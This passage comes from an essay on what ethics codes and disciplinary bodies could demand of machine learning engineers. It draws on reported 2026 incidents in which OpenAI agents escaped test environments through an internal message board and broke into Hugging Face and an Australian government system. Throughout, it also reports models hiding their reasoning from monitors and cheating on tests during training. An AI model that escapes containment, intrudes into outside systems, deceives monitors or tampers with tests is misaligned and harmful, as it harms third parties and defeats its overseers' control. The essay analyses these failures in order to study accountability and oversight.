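Many people who share these worries have stayed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or given monitors a false account of it. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop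 training new models.

Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these doubts are among thousands of employees. But, as in the earlier interviews with engineers, lack of awareness does not seem to be the main problem. Several employees said they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, a concern about who makes the decision.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That last point matters for ethics codes because the right to refuse to approve a release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. An engineer would also need a say in whether to train the model further and what to connect it to during tests.

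### Leaving or staying

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. He argued that safety teams were not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of "making the next model easier to ship". In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) also admitted that he had once ignored warnings about his own work because he wanted to continue it. He has an interest in the outcome, since he was inviting people to do the kind of work done at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build safer AI.

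The best reason to stay, which Bengio concedes, is that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. They see the training logs and can object before a model does any damage. Benton describes safety researchers who worry that less conscientious people would replace them if they left. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a philosopher who had worked on AI risk and joined a lab instead of leaving one. He went to Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the written principles behind it.

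The effect of an engineer's resignation depends on who else leaves. Suppose five engineers review a model's logs, and each has a 30 percent chance of noticing and reporting that it tampers with tests. The chance that at least one reports it is 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵). If one leaves and the replacement has only a 10 percent chance, that falls to 78 percent. If all five are replaced by people like that, it falls to 41 percent. So a single resignation reduces safety only slightly and might be worth it for the publicity, but a mass departure could make the models considerably more dangerous.

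Bengio could answer that the company would not find five replacements quickly, and that he wants that delay. This is plausible for people who know how to train the strongest models, but less so for safety staff, because a company can keep training models without them, at least until a regulator or a serious accident stops it. His advice would therefore slow the race most if the people who build the models followed it, but he addressed it to those who prioritise safety, who are more likely to check models than build them.

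The existing codes offer little help with this choice. NSPE's duty to withdraw from a project depends on applicable standards, which AI engineers lack. Staff could write their own. A team might agree in advance that nobody will approve a release if the model tampers with tests in more than one in 10,000 runs, and that they will all stop work on the release if a manager overrules them. Each member would then know before the deadline whether the others planned to refuse.

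## What a machine learning engineer could be held to when a system misbehaves

A team can agree in advance to stop work if its model tampers with tests too often. A disciplinary body has to judge people who never made such an agreement, so it needs duties that apply to every practitioner and that it can check against facts. No disciplinary body could enforce the most obvious duty, to build aligned systems, today.

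### Results and conduct

French law distinguishes duties of result from duties of conduct. A carrier who agrees to deliver a parcel owes a result, and breaks the contract if the parcel never arrives. A surgeon normally owes only careful conduct, and has done nothing wrong if the patient dies despite proper treatment. Demanding a result is fair when people control the outcome, and practical when everyone can see whether they achieved it. Machine learning engineers don't control whether a system turns out to be aligned, and not everyone can see whether it is.

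There is no agreed test of whether a model is aligned, and good test results only put an upper limit on how often it misbehaves. If a model repairs 3,000 programs without tampering with their tests, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that it tampers in fewer than about one case in 1,000 (the usual approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials). If customers use it for a million repairs a month, it could still tamper about 1,000 times in that month. Even that limit holds only if the customers' programs resemble the trial ones and the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

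Whether a model appears aligned also depends on the setup it runs in. After its agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks computers outside its task. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A board that asked whether the model was aligned would therefore get a different answer for the product than for the model tested in the laboratory.

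A careful team can also fail. Suppose that 80 of 100 teams are careful and each has a 5 percent chance per year of a serious alignment failure, while the other 20 are careless and each has a 20 percent chance. In an average year, four careful teams and four careless ones would have a failure. A board that punished every failure would punish as many careful teams as careless ones, and 16 careless teams would go unpunished.

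Holding the company responsible for a result, as strict liability does, can still make sense. Ending an engineer's career over an outcome she could not control is much harder to justify. But a board could demand a few narrow results that an engineer does control. For example, if she is responsible for the test files, she can make sure the model has no permission to write to them.

### Six duties a board could check

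The existing codes contain most of the necessary duties of conduct, though in vague terms. The table restates six of them for someone who trains or tests models.

| Duty | Existing clause behind it | What a tribunal would check |
|---|---|---|
| Report test results honestly, including failures and gaps | NSPE's rule that professional reports be truthful and include all relevant information | The report against the raw results, and how many runs the team left out |
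| Record known dangers and escalate them | ACM's duty to report signs of risk; NSPE's duty to notify others when overruled | When the engineer first saw the problem, when she wrote it down, and who received the warning |
| Stay within one's competence | The competence clauses of ACM, IEEE and NSPE | Her training and experience, and whether she asked for help |
| Keep logs | The ACM/IEEE-CS duty to document significant problems and their solutions | Whether the logs are complete, and whether the model could have altered them |
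| Approve only what one has checked | The ACM/IEEE-CS requirement of a "well-founded belief" that software is safe | Which evidence she opened before approving |
| Tell those harmed promptly | ACM's clause on notifying people affected by data breaches | When the company knew, when it told them, and whether the message reached someone responsible |

Notification would be the easiest duty to enforce if the code replaced "promptly" with a specific deadline. European data protection law, for instance, normally requires organisations to report personal data breaches to the regulator within 72 hours. ACM's clause would also need broader wording, since it covers people whose data leaks from a system but not people whose computers a model attacks.

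Competence would be the hardest standard to hold an engineer to, because alignment has no accepted qualification. A board could instead ask only whether the engineer told anyone when she found something she did not understand. A duty to escalate such things works only alongside a duty to check before approving, which would have to specify a minimum, such as reading 200 randomly chosen runs.

For all six, the tribunal would have to judge engineers by what they knew at the time. That is difficult after a disaster, because the one alarming entry in a log of thousands of lines then looks obvious.

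### Two intrusions by OpenAI's agents

Two intrusions in the summer of 2026 show how far these duties would extend. Both were alignment failures, since nobody at OpenAI asked for either.

In May and June OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. It had cut many of the agents off from the internet and from one another, but they found ways to leave messages on an internal software service and to reach the internet through it. In July the company tested one of the research models and its GPT-5.6 Sol model on finding and exploiting security flaws. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for the answers elsewhere. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July and took passwords and keys, some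 internal data and four private collections of code.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and learned only the following week that OpenAI's agents were responsible, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with its public models or datasets, according to The Record.

In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI model was researching on 18 June how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. It had trouble finding the figures, so it gained access to non-public parts of a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme. OpenAI's statement in Gibson (2026), *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, lists internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics among the things the model retrieved. The company found no evidence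 that the model had reached anyone's medical records. It discovered the intrusion in August, while reviewing old training and test runs because of the Hugging Face incident.

### Training, testing and monitoring

OpenAI's later analysis found that agents cheated in increasingly elaborate ways during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced the cheating. An engineer who saw this and told nobody would have breached the duty to escalate. But OpenAI found the trend afterwards, using monitors it had improved with hindsight, and the public record doesn't show whether anyone noticed it at the time. In late May, an internal team did see some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board, but it is unclear whom that team told.

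The people who built the test environment have a fairly good defence, because OpenAI had tested it and the agents escaped by combining flaws nobody had known about. The decision to restart the tests looks harder to defend. Agents had taken control of the software service in late June, and their activity stopped it working on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the escape routes it knew of and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents found another way out the next day.

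Whoever approved the restart should have had a well-founded belief that the tests were now safe. They may have had one, because the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. If anyone was at fault, it may have been somebody who knew and did not tell them, or managers who had never decided who should be told.

The most specific decision in the record came on 27 June, when on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop a test. They had traced a monitoring alert to test agents that were using the software service as a message board and as a route into the network. A tribunal would want the written record of that alert, the reasons for the advice, and the names of the people who received it. It would also ask whether the staff were competent to judge. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that such behaviour may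 not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident and can require several kinds of specialist. A security expert could have recognised the network activity but missed what it implied about the model.

The on-call staff may not have had a clear rule to break. OpenAI has since said that staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Advice like that given on 27 June would probably be a clear breach of that rule, because the staff had confirmed that the activity was real.

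OpenAI also ran the July tests without the automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The tests measured the ability to carry out cyberattacks, so OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the safeguards that block them, but that reason doesn't apply to monitors that only read and raise an alarm. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Running the tests without monitors could have violated the duty to check before approving, but it may have been a manager's decision about computing costs rather than something an engineer overlooked.

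### Release and notification

The research model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face was never released, nor was the one that entered the Australian system. The duty to check before approving therefore has to apply to any run where a model can use tools that might reach the outside world.

OpenAI's record is most damaging on notification. It linked the Hugging Face intrusion to its agents on 20 July and told the company that day. It was far slower in the Australian case. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 29 days later, and sent the email to an address for security tips from the public. The agency opened it about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after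 OpenAI sent it. Services Australia was responsible for part of that delay, but a phone call to the right person would have avoided most of it.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Hospitals and airlines are also tempted to wait for the full story. A good rule would require a short first notice by a deadline and a fuller one later.

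The email also reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's statement of 29 September listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. This discrepancy doesn't prove dishonesty, because OpenAI may have learned more in the 19 days between the email and the statement. A tribunal could settle whether the email was dishonest by comparing it with the security team's notes from before 10 September.

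Even here, the breach is easier to attribute to OpenAI than to a person. An engineer may have asked to notify Australia in August and heard from a lawyer that it was too early. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised that there would "be legal consequences" (Hall, *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*). He later called OpenAI constructive and open in its dealings with the government (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). In October the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). No engineer appears to have answered publicly for the incident.

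In one of its two main documents about Hugging Face, a blog post dated 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response. In the other, a technical report of the same date, it wrote that they "could have". The difference would matter a great deal in a disciplinary case, because "should have" suggests that somebody fell short of a standard, while "could have" suggests only that events might have gone better. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the technical report contains none of the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. Without that reasoning, outsiders can identify decisions that deserve an explanation but can't say whether any individual was at fault.

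### Many hands

In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it can be hard to hold any of them responsible for the outcome. At OpenAI, one team saw the message board in May, on-call staff let the test continue in June, and leaders repaired the service in July without knowing what the agents had been doing with it. Each of them may have acted reasonably on the information they had.

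Duties of conduct make this easier, because a board can ask what each person did without deciding who caused the intrusion. But it might then find that everyone had done their part and the agents had attacked Hugging Face anyway. To prevent that, someone has to be responsible for considering everyone's work together. A code could require each large run to have a named person in charge, who must read the record of earlier incidents before restarting the run. OpenAI's plan moves toward this by specifying who may pause a run, who contacts the people affected and who approves a restart.

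In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that calling AI systems "autonomous" draws attention away from the human decisions behind their behaviour, such as which permissions to give them. This is a fair criticism of anyone who blames the agents for the missing monitors, but it is less convincing about the escape itself. Although people chose the training and the tests, nobody gave the agents permission to enter Hugging Face. Tracing every act back to a human choice exaggerates how much control the humans had.

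Speed makes the problem worse. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). At ten seconds each, a person would need about 194 hours to read them, or nearly five working weeks. A duty to keep logs is therefore of little use unless software helps read them. The logs must also be stored where the agents can't reach them, because these agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure.

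When AI agents write most of a company's code, the engineer who approves a change may know little about it. Suppose she can carefully review 300 lines an hour for four hours a day, and agents produce 12,000 lines a day that need her approval. She can review only a tenth of them. If the ethics code lets her approve only what she has checked, she must either hold up the other nine-tenths or break the rule by approving code she has not reviewed. It would be unfair to discipline her for a workload that her managers set, so the rule would have to apply to them too.

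*(No) Separation of Concerns* suggests that teams keep each agent-written change small enough for a person to review, decide which choices an agent must refer to a human, watch for changes to tests, and record who approved what. A tribunal could check whether a team had done each of these, and watching for changes to tests would directly catch the model that tampers with them. These practices would also slow the work down, so a company under pressure from competitors may not adopt them unless its rivals do.

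### Auditors before engineers

Independent auditors might be a better group to professionalise first. An auditor's job is to examine evidence and sign an opinion, which suits duties of conduct well. There would be far fewer auditors than engineers, and an auditor who refuses to sign risks losing a client but not millions of dollars in the client's shares.

Governments already want people who can scrutinize AI systems independently. A White House task force has reportedly given AI developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. In Britain, BCS leads a consortium of officials, companies, standards bodies and practitioners that works on AI assurance for the government. O'Sullivan reported that Emma Logan of BCS called assurance an "emerging profession" and compared it to other fields in which society came to demand independent scrutiny. O'Sullivan also reported that the field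 is at an early stage, with people using the term in different ways and career routes still developing. With no established profession to hire from, a company in a hurry might choose whichever auditor is available and undemanding.

A professional title does not guarantee independence. Accountants had licences and codes of ethics long before 2001, when the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and about $27 million for other services. Congress responded by restricting the other services that auditors may sell to their clients and by creating a board to inspect audit firms.

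The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment that changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors working under the ordinary rules often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Those working under the new rules reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

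This is unusually strong evidence that better professional conduct can lead to safer results, and it came from changing who chose and paid the auditors. A rule that tells AI developers to hire their own auditors would not make that change. The comparison is also limited because no instrument measures alignment the way accepted instruments measure pollution in a chimney, so a second auditor could not easily show that the first was wrong. For now, auditors could more reliably check conduct: whether the monitors were running, whether anyone answered the alerts, and whether victims were told in time.

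The Hugging Face incident shows how much an outside investigation depends on access. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work on its premises for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment, which protects its independence, but unpaid investigations would be hard to sustain across a whole industry. The researchers concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation process, according to METR's statement in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. They could therefore learn much more about what the agents did than about how staff had responded to the warnings in May and June.

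METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. It now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An auditor investigating people's conduct would also need staff messages and interviews, which companies will be even less willing to provide.

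Auditors would still depend on the engineers for information. An auditor who visited OpenAI in early June could have learned about the message board only if the team that saw it in late May had recorded what they saw or was willing to talk about it.
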